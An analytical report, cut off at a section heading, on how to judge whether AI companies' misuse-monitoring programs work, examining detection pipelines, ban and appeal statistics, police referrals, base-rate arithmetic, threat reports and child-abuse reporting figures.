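# Measuring whether safety monitoring programs at AI companies actually work

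## What monitoring programs at AI companies do, and what it means for them to work

Companies that run AI chatbots have monitoring programs to detect and respond to misuse, such as fraud, hacking, child abuse and violent threats. Software scans conversations for signs of misuse, and employees read some of what it flags. The company may then warn the user, close the account or, in rare cases, contact the police. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each describe their programs publicly, and OpenAI and Anthropic also publish counts of what their programs produce.

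Those counts measure how much work a program does. It is harder to tell whether that work prevents any harm. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals (reports of users to the police or another authority on the company's own initiative) in the third quarter. It said these referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no earlier quarter for comparison, no number of arrests or charges, and no number of users or conversations behind the total. OpenAI supported its claim about disrupting plots only with links to two news stories.

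### From a flagged message to a ban

If a man tells a chatbot over several weeks that he wants to hurt someone he knows, automated systems check his messages first, and no employee reads them as he types. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI lists its tools as classifiers (models that sort text into categories such as threats or spam), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Anthropic builds its classifiers from its chatbot, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), several classifiers can run at once during a conversation, each checking for one kind of harm.

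One angry message proves little, so the companies also look for patterns across messages. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, OpenAI's investigators of scams and influence campaigns focus on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, scores each customer on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and how deliberate the behaviour looks. Repeated attempts to break a model's safety training raise the score. Anthropic uses what it calls hierarchical summarization, in which a system summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together. This can identify an account whose messages look innocent individually.

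Automated monitoring can change a conversation before a person sees the flag. If a classifier flags that a user may be seeking malware, Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's prompt to steer the reply. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic can stop Claude from replying.

People outside the company can also report problems. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* commits the company to reviewing user reports as quickly as possible. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested the reporting form for EU users and got no response to 19 of its 20 reports (*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*). The reports were about harmful answers that ChatGPT had given to a researcher posing as a 13-year-old, so the test is evidence about the reporting channel but doesn't show how OpenAI handles reports about dangerous users.

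Companies then review the flagged material. At OpenAI, trained staff read the flagged passage together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, give it low priority, find a violation or escalate it for closer study. At Microsoft, another AI model checks the flagged material by default, though Microsoft may check only a sample. An employee steps in when the model's confidence falls below a threshold or when automated review is unavailable. Customers with very sensitive data can apply to have no human review, but Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate. Knowing that a company has "human review" is therefore not enough to know how many flagged cases a person reads.

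For lesser violations, the company usually warns the user first. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* describes a warning as "a notice, not an immediate suspension", with deactivation possible if the violations continue. An automated system keeps each account's history and sends these warnings. A human has typically reviewed the individual violations before OpenAI terminates an account, according to its transparency report for 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The man in our example would probably get no warning, because OpenAI has a zero-tolerance policy for anyone who uses its tools to assist violence and aims to revoke their access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to block new ones.

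Banned users can appeal. At OpenAI, an employee reads the appeal, and the company reverses the ban if the appeal succeeds. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* directs banned users to log in and fill out a form. The same page lists opening an account from an unsupported location as one reason for a ban, so some of the people appealing may have broken a rule without endangering anybody. Appeals can correct mistaken bans but not failures to ban dangerous accounts, because nobody appeals a decision to leave an account open.

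### Reports to the police

OpenAI handles most violations, including most bans for violence, directly with the user. If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, the company investigates in more detail, using structured criteria to assess the level of risk and consulting mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. It notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A case can qualify even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time.

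In one unusually well-documented case, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a breakup in March 2026, and went on to write that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He wrote that he would wait for her in the car park of a sports facility and shoot her and then himself if she turned him down. He also claimed to have bought several guns, though his lawyer later said he owned none. OpenAI's systems flagged the conversation, the company reviewed it and reported him to the FBI, and the FBI passed the information to Florida police, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*.

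The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, drawing on *USA Today*, reported the rest of the case in *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). In May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of chat records. Officers visited the man's ex-girlfriend, who had kept many screenshots of his harassing and threatening messages. They arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation with no prison term.

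Anthropic also makes such reports. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas.

### The chain from detection to harm averted

Did OpenAI's report save a life? For the answer to be yes, a whole series of things has to be true. The man must have been dangerous, the detector must have flagged him, the reviewers must have read him correctly, the police must have done something useful with the report, and he must have been going to attack if they had not. As a rough formula:

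harm averted = real plans × share detected × share judged correctly × share stopped × share that would otherwise have ended in harm

Each factor can fail. The detector can miss a user who writes in slang or never mentions the plan. A reviewer can mistake a real plan for fiction, or fiction for a real plan. A banned user can open another account or switch to a rival's chatbot. The company may also never send a report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to Tumbler Ridge, the Canadian town where a mass shooting took place, because the company had banned an account without alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

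A company may also send a report that its recipients can do little with. One of the two news stories that OpenAI cited in October concerned a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of planning to kill his young son. OpenAI told the FBI, the FBI told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt. According to Rijo, his lawyer argues that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. An officer in the Florida case said the records there also lacked the replies, but thought the messages showed repeated rehearsal and planning. Without the replies, police have more difficulty telling whether a user was planning a crime, writing a story or responding to prompting from the chatbot.

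The last factor, whether harm would have followed without the intervention, is the one nobody can look up. In an invented example, a company faces 1,000 real plans, detects 90% of them, judges 90% of those correctly, and stops half of the plans it correctly acts on. If one in 50 would have ended in an attack, its 810 correct interventions prevent about eight attacks. If only one in 5,000 would have, the same 810 interventions prevent, on average, less than a tenth of an attack, but the company's records would look identical.

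The formula could also overstate the yield, because it treats the factors as independent when the people most set on violence may well be the ones most willing to open a second account. But it understates the yield by leaving out lesser harms and people who never tried to misuse the chatbot because they expected to be caught. In Florida, the stalking was already under way, and the arrest gave the police a means to stop it whether or not a murder would have followed.

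### The basic measures

An activity measure counts what the program did, such as OpenAI's 200 referrals. An outcome measure tracks the harm the program is meant to reduce, or a step close to that harm, such as the number of people a chatbot's users defraud each year. Companies publish activity measures because they already have the numbers in their own systems. To measure outcomes, they would need to know what happened to people after they left the chat, and companies often cannot identify those people.

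Some measures fall between the two and describe how well detection works. Prevalence is the share of all conversations, views or users that involve a given violation, whether or not anyone detected it. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reports a similar figure, OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning, though it concerns users at risk rather than rule-breakers. Recall is the share of real violations that the program catches. If 500 users run scams and the company finds 300 of them, recall is 60%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations. If the company flags 400 accounts to find those 300 scammers, precision is 75%.

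When a company lowers the threshold for a flag, it usually catches more of the scammers but also flags more innocent people, so recall rises and precision falls. Precision is easier to measure, because the company can estimate it by having experts recheck a sample of its flags. To measure recall, the company has to know about the violations it missed, which are not in its list of cases.

According to the European Commission, EU law requires services to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. OpenAI's response for 2024 gives little data for calculating either. On account terminations, OpenAI wrote that internal experts regularly review the work of its human moderators. On automated checks of custom versions of ChatGPT, it cited a new moderation model that had improved by 42% on an internal test, measured by "area under precision recall curve". The curve shows how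 precision falls as the threshold loosens and recall rises, and the area beneath it summarizes that trade-off in one number. The 42% figure shows that the new model did better than the old one on that test, but it doesn't give the live system's precision or recall at the threshold OpenAI uses.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the program. In the Florida case, the woman might have taken her screenshots to the police herself, and they might have arrested him a month later. Or she might never have gone, and the threats might have continued or something much worse might have happened. If he wrote in March that he would kill her by the end of the month, as 박's dating implies, that date had passed by the time the sheriff's office received the chat records in May. This is weak evidence against an imminent attack, since stalkers can miss their own deadlines and still be dangerous.

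Displacement is the movement of misuse to another account, service or method after enforcement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model. Banning such an operator from ChatGPT may only move more of the work elsewhere, though OpenAI would still record a successful ban.

### Why a rising number of bans is ambiguous

Suppose 100,000 accounts break a company's rules in some period, and the company finds and bans half of them. Its next report shows 100,000 bans, up from 50,000. Abuse may have doubled to 200,000 accounts, with the company still finding half. Detection may have improved so that the company now finds all 100,000 violators. The company may have widened its rules so that another 100,000 accounts count as violators, even though nobody's behavior has changed. Or it may have banned 50,000 accounts that broke no rules,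 in addition to the 50,000 violators it was already finding.

The public is worse off in the first of these worlds and probably better off in the second, but a reader of the report could not tell which one they were in. Real figures mix all of these causes, and they also include repeat offenders, since one person can open five accounts and be banned five times. The half-yearly total of banned accounts rose about tenfold between Anthropic's *Platform Security* (February 2025) and its *System Trust and Reporting* (July 2026), and any of these causes could have contributed. A falling total would be no easier to interpret, because it could come from deterrence or from a classifier that had stopped working.

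### Base rates: looking for one user in a million

The base rate is the share of people screened who are true cases. When it is very low, even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any company's system.

A hypothetical chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom one in a million, or 1,200 people, is planning violence. Its detector has a recall of 90%, so it flags 1,080 of the planners. Its false alarm rate is 0.1%, so it also flags one in every thousand of the other users, or about 1.2 million people. Trained reviewers then read every flagged case and keep 90% of the true ones and 0.1% of the false ones.

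| Stage | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 1,200 | about 1.2 billion | 0.0001% |
| After the detector | 1,080 | about 1.2 million | about 0.09% |
| After human review | 972 | about 1,200 | about 45% |

The general rule, with b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false alarm rate, is:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

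When b is one in a million, precision depends mainly on f, the false alarm rate. Raising the detector's recall from 90% to 99% barely changes its precision, which stays at about 0.1%. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, raises precision after human review from 45% to about 89% and reduces the amount reviewers have to read by nine-tenths. The original detector would be much more precise for something more common. If b were 0.15%, the rate OpenAI estimated for signs of suicidal planning, 57% of its flags would be correct before human review.

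Reading the cases takes the most labour. At five minutes each, 1.2 million cases a week take 100,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 2,500 people. After review, more than half of the people left on the list are not planning anything. The detector has missed 120 of the 1,200 planners and reviewers have missed another 108, for a total of 228.

It is generous to assume that reviewers would keep only 0.1% of the innocent conversations that reach them, because these are the ones that most resemble a threat, such as drafts of thrillers, dark jokes and rants about a former boss. If reviewers kept 1% instead, some 12,000 innocent users would stay on the list and precision would drop to about 7%.

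OpenAI actually made a little over 200 referrals in a quarter, or about 15 a week, compared with more than 2,000 cases a week left over in the example. The referral count is consistent with any of three explanations. People planning violence on ChatGPT may be much rarer than one in a million, OpenAI may require far more than planning before it considers a threat imminent and credible, or it may find only a small share of the cases that exist.

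### What happens when staff work to the number

If a manager simplifies all this by tying bonuses to one figure, that figure may become a worse measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

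The number of bans bears at least some relation to how much abuse staff have dealt with, as long as nobody is paid by the ban. Once staff are paid that way, the easiest way to raise the number is to ban spam accounts by the thousand and put off the slow, doubtful case of a possible stalker. If reviewers are rewarded for precision instead, they will drop every case they are unsure of, which lowers recall. A target for referrals encourages staff to send the police anything alarming, and officers then have to do the sorting that the company did not. Even the rate of successful appeals can be lowered in two ways, because a company can make fewer mistakes or read appeals less sympathetically.

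Targets on two opposed measures, such as precision and recall, are harder to game than a target on one. But a company cannot calculate recall from its own records, so in practice staff face pressure on precision. Publishing results puts similar pressure on the company as a whole. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, to cover "the effectiveness of our safeguards". It has not committed to particular metrics, and Rijo observed that its wording lets the company decide which findings are meaningful. OpenAI can therefore choose which figures to publish after seeing the results. Fixing the list of metrics in advance would prevent this, but it would also give staff a target.

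## Account bans and threat reports: what the published figures show

Twice a year, Anthropic publishes how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many bans it reversed. The rows in the table below come, in order, from its pages of February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The two right-hand columns are ratios of figures in the other columns.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
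|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

The number of bans fell by more than a third in early 2025, then doubled, then grew almost eightfold in the first half of 2026. Anthropic doesn't explain any of these changes on the four pages. The obvious possible causes are more users, more automated sign-ups, better detection and wider rules.

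### Why did bans rise eightfold?

The pages don't give the number of users, so revenue must serve as a rough proxy for growth. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025 and $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives nearly $4.6 billion for all of 2025, which leaves about $3.4 billion for the second half. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, revenue grew a little under fivefold and bans almost eightfold. The two are closer over the full year from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, when revenue rose to 14 times its earlier level and bans to 16.5 times.

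On those numbers, growth could explain most of the rise. But revenue is a poor guide to the number of accounts, because a large company can spend millions of dollars through a few accounts while people on the free plan pay nothing. Growth also doesn't explain early 2025. Anthropic earned about three times as much in those six months as in all of 2024, but it banned fewer accounts than in the previous six months.

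A handful of people could produce a jump of this size by automating sign-ups. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers who provide access to Claude in places where Anthropic doesn't sell it, such as China. They spread the traffic over networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts. If Anthropic banned all 20,000 every week and the reseller replaced them each time, that network would add about 520,000 bans in half a year. Twenty such networks would add more than 10 million, roughly the whole increase.

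The appeals data don't fit this explanation well. Resellers who use scripts to open thousands of accounts have little reason to appeal each ban, so a surge in automated accounts should have lowered the number of appeals per ban. That rate barely changed, from 3.6 to 3.5 per 100 bans, while the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. This suggests that many of the additional bans affected real customers. However, the resellers may have automated their appeals too, which would be worthwhile if one in ten succeeds.

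Better detection could plausibly explain the eightfold jump, but it is hard to tell when detection improved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports, from the company's filing for its stock market listing, that Anthropic expanded its systems for spotting violations in August and September 2026. That expansion will affect the next count, but it came too late to have caused the jump. Anthropic had added new detectors earlier, including one for child abuse images, but it hasn't published how many more violators they find.

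In February and August 2025, Anthropic described its enforcement as a response to violations of its Usage Policy, which lists what people may not do with Claude. From January 2026 it also named its consumer and commercial terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which limits the countries where people may use Claude. Bans doubled in the first period that Anthropic reported with this longer list. The list was the same in July 2026, so the change of wording can't explain the much bigger jump that followed. The new wording may not reflect a change in practice either, since Anthropic could have been banning people for their location before it said so.

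A company can also enforce an old rule more strictly. *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (Meduza, 2026) reports that in October 2026 users complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents. If they are right, the next total will include their bans, whatever they used Claude for. Since then, some rules have become stricter and others looser. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) describes changes from November 2026 that prohibit networks of fake websites meant to sway AI answers, drop the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting by political campaigns and take journalism off the list of high-risk uses. The count for the second half of 2026 will therefore cover two sets of rules.

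Neither growth nor wording alone can explain the figures in the table, and automated sign-ups alone seem unlikely to. Stricter enforcement against a larger customer base, combined with a large but unknown number of fraudulent accounts, would fit all the figures, but so would several other combinations.

A breakdown of bans by reason would help most in deciding between these explanations. If nine million of the 11.4 million banned accounts had broken a rule about location, the jump would have almost nothing to do with dangerous use. Anthropic could also publish how old the accounts were when it banned them, because scripts probably created the accounts that never sent a message and probably didn't create those with a year of paid use. Readers could calculate a ban rate if Anthropic published the number of active accounts. To measure how much of the jump came from better detection, Anthropic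 could run its late-2025 detectors on a random sample of accounts from 2026 and count how many of the bans those detectors would have missed.

None of this requires a new kind of record. Anthropic needs to know why it banned an account when it rules on an appeal, and it already splits its child abuse reports by detection method.

### Why the appeal figures are not an error rate

About 4% of appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded in late 2024 and about 11% in early 2026. Neither this success rate nor the share of all bans reversed (42,000 of 11.4 million, or about one in 270) shows what fraction of bans were wrongful.

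More than 96% of the bans in early 2026 were not appealed, and nobody outside Anthropic knows what a fair review of them would find. If 2% of all the bans were mistakes (228,000 accounts), and 18% of those users appealed and all won, Anthropic would have reversed about 42,000 bans. It would have published about the same number of reversals if only 0.5% of the bans were mistakes (57,000 accounts) and three-quarters of those users appealed and won.

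People who appeal bans also differ from those who don't. Someone who has lost months of work has a strong reason to appeal, while someone who was trying out a free account may just switch to another chatbot. A scammer has nothing to lose by appealing. Appealed bans could therefore include a higher or lower share of mistakes than bans that nobody appeals.

Anthropic also reviews its own bans. Its Safeguards team designs the detection systems and, according to Anthropic's help page, looks into why an account was disabled when its owner appeals. A team that shares the assumptions behind a bad rule will tend to uphold the bans the rule produced. Reversals are ambiguous too, because the ban may have been a mistake or the reviewer may have given a real offender a second chance.

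The rise from 3% to 11% within half a year is still a warning sign. The simplest explanation is that the newer bans were less accurate, though more lenient reviewers or a different set of appellants would have the same effect. Appeals also rose from fewer than 300 a day to about 2,200, and Anthropic doesn't disclose on these pages whether it hired enough people to read them.

Independent reviewers could estimate the share of bans that are wrongful by judging a random sample, including bans that nobody appealed. If 2% of all bans were wrongful, even a sample of 2,000 would normally give an estimate within about 0.6 percentage points of the true rate.

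### From a lead to a ban: the "No Bell" case

A count of bans doesn't show who lost access or what they were doing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish some of this information in threat reports, where their investigators describe selected cases in detail. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing these reports, and October 2025.

*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) includes one of the more detailed cases, an influence operation that OpenAI named "No Bell". A tip from Meta led OpenAI to a ChatGPT account, probably in Russia, whose user wrote articles and social media posts about African politics. The user mostly prompted in English but sometimes pasted in Russian instructions from someone described as a manager. One article proposed the president of Angola for the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user said the point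 was to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

The investigators then searched for the text outside ChatGPT and found some of it on Facebook pages that posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. According to Facebook's settings, a few of the pages had administrators in Russia and Ukraine. A page called "Kenya Watchtower" was originally called "Farmtown5". The longer articles had appeared on African news sites under the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no record of him in Norway's national research database or the university's library. His photograph matched the profile picture of a law student in St Petersburg.

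OpenAI banned the account and Meta banned the Facebook pages. OpenAI then rated the operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an influence operation has spread. Ben Nimmo devised the scale before joining OpenAI, where he now co-writes the threat reports. An operation that stays on one platform without spreading is in Category 1. One that reaches several communities on several platforms is in Category 3, and one that reaches mainstream media is in Category 4. OpenAI placed "No Bell" at the low end of Category 4. Its largest Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers, but real news sites had carried the Godsin articles.

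Another operation in the same report, "Fish Food", supplied posts to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers. One of its posts on X received more than 150,000 views. OpenAI put the operation at the top of Category 3 on its scale, below "No Bell", because no mainstream outlet had picked up its material. The rating therefore reflects the kinds of places the material reached rather than how many people read it or changed their minds.

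It also describes the operation before the ban. OpenAI doesn't report whether new Godsin articles kept appearing afterwards, which readers would need to know to judge whether the ban did any good. The user could plausibly have moved to another company's model, having already experimented with Google's Gemini.

### What selected cases can establish

Cases like this one are good evidence of how operations work. In "Fish Food", the operator generated seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views. The least viewed, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. Because the AI had written all the posts in one batch, OpenAI concluded that the number of followers mattered more than the writing. This is close to a natural experiment, though a tiny one. If an operation's reach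 depends on accounts it controls elsewhere, a monitoring program that bans it from the chatbot may not reduce that reach very much.

Threat reports can also connect events on different services. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who has since become prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT only because the user came back. It found matching hashtags and cartoons on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, none with much of an audience. A count of refusals would have recorded the original request as a success.

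There is much less evidence about harm. OpenAI banned a network in Cambodia that ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men, and the scammers' messages implied they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify either claim. Scammers may exaggerate in reports to their bosses, and they may leave out victims they handled without ChatGPT. In another case, OpenAI found drafts of suspicious emails to American officials and policy analysts but couldn't establish that anyone had sent them.

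Cases like these can't be used to work out what share of operations a company catches. Forty networks might be nearly all of them or one in a hundred. Companies also choose which cases to write up, and they don't always choose the most damaging. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two Chinese campaigns against data centres, American tech policy and OpenAI itself. OpenAI put their reach in Category 1, the lowest, but said they deserved attention because of what they revealed about the operators' intentions. That is a reasonable basis for choosing them, but it isn't evidence that campaigns against AI companies are especially common.

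Leads from outside could supply part of the missing number. Suppose that in one year Meta finds 20 influence operations that got their text from ChatGPT, and OpenAI was already investigating 12 of them. OpenAI's recall would be about 60% for the kind of operation Meta can see. This estimate would be too high if the same mistakes exposed operations to both companies, and it wouldn't cover scams that don't use Facebook. OpenAI would only have to publish whether it already knew about the account when each lead came in. It apparently didn't know about "No Bell" before it received a lead.

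### Do attackers gain speed or new abilities?

OpenAI's October 2025 report repeats a claim found elsewhere in this literature, that malicious users "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster, not gain novel offensive capability". Google's threat analysts reached a similar conclusion about Gemini in January 2025. If this is true, monitoring programs are dealing with familiar crimes at higher volume, and the stakes are lower than many people fear.

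The companies know only about the users they detect. Investigators and classifiers learn from past cases, so they recognise familiar methods more easily than new ones. One would therefore expect to see forty familiar cases whether attackers had gained no new abilities or a few had gained them and escaped notice.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work at Anthropic, provide the best data on the question in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to entries in ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. It doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

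Between the first and second six months, the share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from about 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. The ratio of these riskier accounts to low-risk ones rose from about 0.5 to 1.3, so detection could explain the whole rise if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching and documenting riskier accounts relative to the others. That would be a large improvement in six months, though a possible one. The researchers also saw more users asking for help inside networks they had already broken into, so some of the rise probably reflects a real change in attackers' behavior.

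The 832 accounts don't show that the number of attackers is growing, though the authors also list that as a finding. They picked accounts with enough detail to classify, and a hand-picked sample can't measure the size of the group it came from. Next year's sample will be even harder to compare with this one, because Anthropic has used these results to retune its classifiers towards the riskiest users.

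All 13,873 actions in the study fitted a technique that was already in the catalogue. This is weak support for OpenAI's claim about new abilities, because the method sorted actions into existing categories and could hardly have produced another result. Guru and colleagues make a similar point about their most dangerous case, a spying campaign disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which the attackers broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. The attackers used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. They differed from those accounts in having Claude carry out many stages of the attack by itself and choose its next steps as it went, which the catalogue has no entry for.

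A skilled team could already perform every step, so for such a team this counts as speed. But the study also found people of low and middling skill using Claude in live operations, and for someone who couldn't previously move through a company's network, doing so is a new ability. OpenAI's statement also describes the models of 2025, and such a claim needs retesting with each stronger generation.

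A better test would start with the victims. Investigators called in after a break-in see the attack whether or not an AI company noticed anything, so they could look for cases in which the attackers did something beyond their known skills and ask the AI companies whether they had caught the attackers' accounts. Anthropic has contributed some of its results to the telecoms company Verizon's annual report on data breaches, but that work did not include this comparison.

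### The proposal for AI transparency reports

In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI companies should publish transparency reports, as social media companies do. They wanted the reports to include four items for every category of harmful output. The right-hand column below compares their list with what Anthropic and OpenAI now publish about users who break the rules.

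| The proposal asks for | What the two companies publish |
|---|---|
| A definition of the harm and the method of detecting it | Usage policies, and general descriptions of the detectors |
| How often it occurred in the period | An OpenAI estimate for signs of suicidal planning; no frequencies on Anthropic's transparency pages |
| How the company enforces its rules, and how effectively | Descriptions of the process, Anthropic's ban and appeal totals, selected threat cases; no measure of effectiveness |
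| What filters and other safeguards it uses, and how effectively | Descriptions, and some results from internal tests, such as OpenAI's 42% improvement |

The companies have largely provided the descriptions that each request asked for, but have left out most of the measurements. OpenAI's promised Community Safety Report may change that in 2027. European law has helped only a little so far. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* covers only the features the law applies to, and much of the enforcement it describes is blocking web addresses in search results.

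Narayanan and Kapoor thought companies could afford the measurement, because a small sample of conversations is enough to estimate a frequency, and classifiers could pick out the conversations that an expert needs to read. They still expected companies to resist, because experts and reviewers for many languages cost money, bad results could damage a company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits, and data about how people use a chatbot could help competitors.

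Anthropic does not explain on its transparency pages why it leaves out a breakdown of its bans. A stronger argument than those three is that details help people evade detection. One of the Chinese groups in OpenAI's June 2026 report had studied Facebook's enforcement closely and kept backup accounts, and it would presumably read an AI company's disclosures just as closely. That is a good reason to keep thresholds and detection signals secret, but a weak one for withholding the share of bans that concern location, fraud or hacking, which would teach an attacker very little. Anthropic evidently considers some statistics safe to release, since it published how often hackers used each of several dozen techniques.

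Anthropic's stock market filing includes a figure that the transparency pages lack. The company estimated that customers who violated its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). The estimate counts only the customers Anthropic identified, so it doesn't measure how common violations are, and the company warned that it may change as monitoring uncovers activity it had missed. Unlike the count of 11.4 million bans, though, it is expressed as a share of a total. Anthropic also told investors that cutting these customers off could slow its growth.

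## Child abuse reports from AI companies: from submission to investigation

OpenAI decides when to tell the police about a violent threat, but US law requires it and other online companies to report any apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they become aware of to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that runs the national tipline. Since 2024, they must also report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. Because NCMEC receives every company's reports and passes them on to police, it can judge from outside the companies whether the reports are useful.

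In *Testimony of Staca Shehan*, Shehan (2026) told a Senate subcommittee on behalf of NCMEC that the reporting law doesn't require companies to look for abuse or to send timely or substantive information. A company may therefore have little to report because it never scans its service, and even a company that scans everything can send nearly blank forms.

### The route of a report

Suppose a user uploads an abuse image to a chatbot. Software flags it, and the company bans the account and files a report with NCMEC's CyberTipline. NCMEC compares the image with files its analysts have already labelled and tries to locate the user or the child. Most reports that stay in the United States then go to one of the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, whose detectives can investigate, hand the case to local police or close it. But most reports go abroad; according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline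 Report*, 77% of that year's reports concerned users outside the US.

NCMEC classifies reports as "referrals" or "informational". Referrals contain enough information for police to use, usually the user's details, the image and a possible location. Informational reports contain too little, or concern a viral image that companies have already reported many times. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports in 2025, about one in 400, because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger.

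### OpenAI's totals

OpenAI's half-yearly count of reports has risen more than a hundredfold in two years. The first row below comes from Park (2024), a letter to two senators from OpenAI's head of policy for the US and Canada. The second is from OpenAI's child safety report for that period, and the third is from its *Trust & transparency* page.

| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
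|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

OpenAI doesn't explain the rise in any of these documents, but it may be partly because the average report contained fewer files, as the last column shows. Between the first two periods, reports rose 79-fold and pieces of content only 23-fold. If the average report in 2025 had still contained 3.4 files, OpenAI would have sent about 22,000 reports instead of 75,000. The file count is also imperfect, because OpenAI may report the same file more than once if it appears in different accounts.

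OpenAI also seems to have widened its search. Park described software that detected abuse images when users tried to upload them to OpenAI's image tools. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), by the following September the company was also using a classifier to detect new abuse material in uploads to its products, and was reporting requests for such material as well as uploads. More people were probably using ChatGPT too. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) attributed a decade of growth in CyberTipline reports largely to growth in the number of social media accounts.

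The next total may also shift because OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would warn users who try to find abusive material and pause their accounts for 24 hours. Repeated violations may lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If OpenAI used to report some of these users after a first attempt, the count could fall without any change in what users do.

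### Known images and new ones

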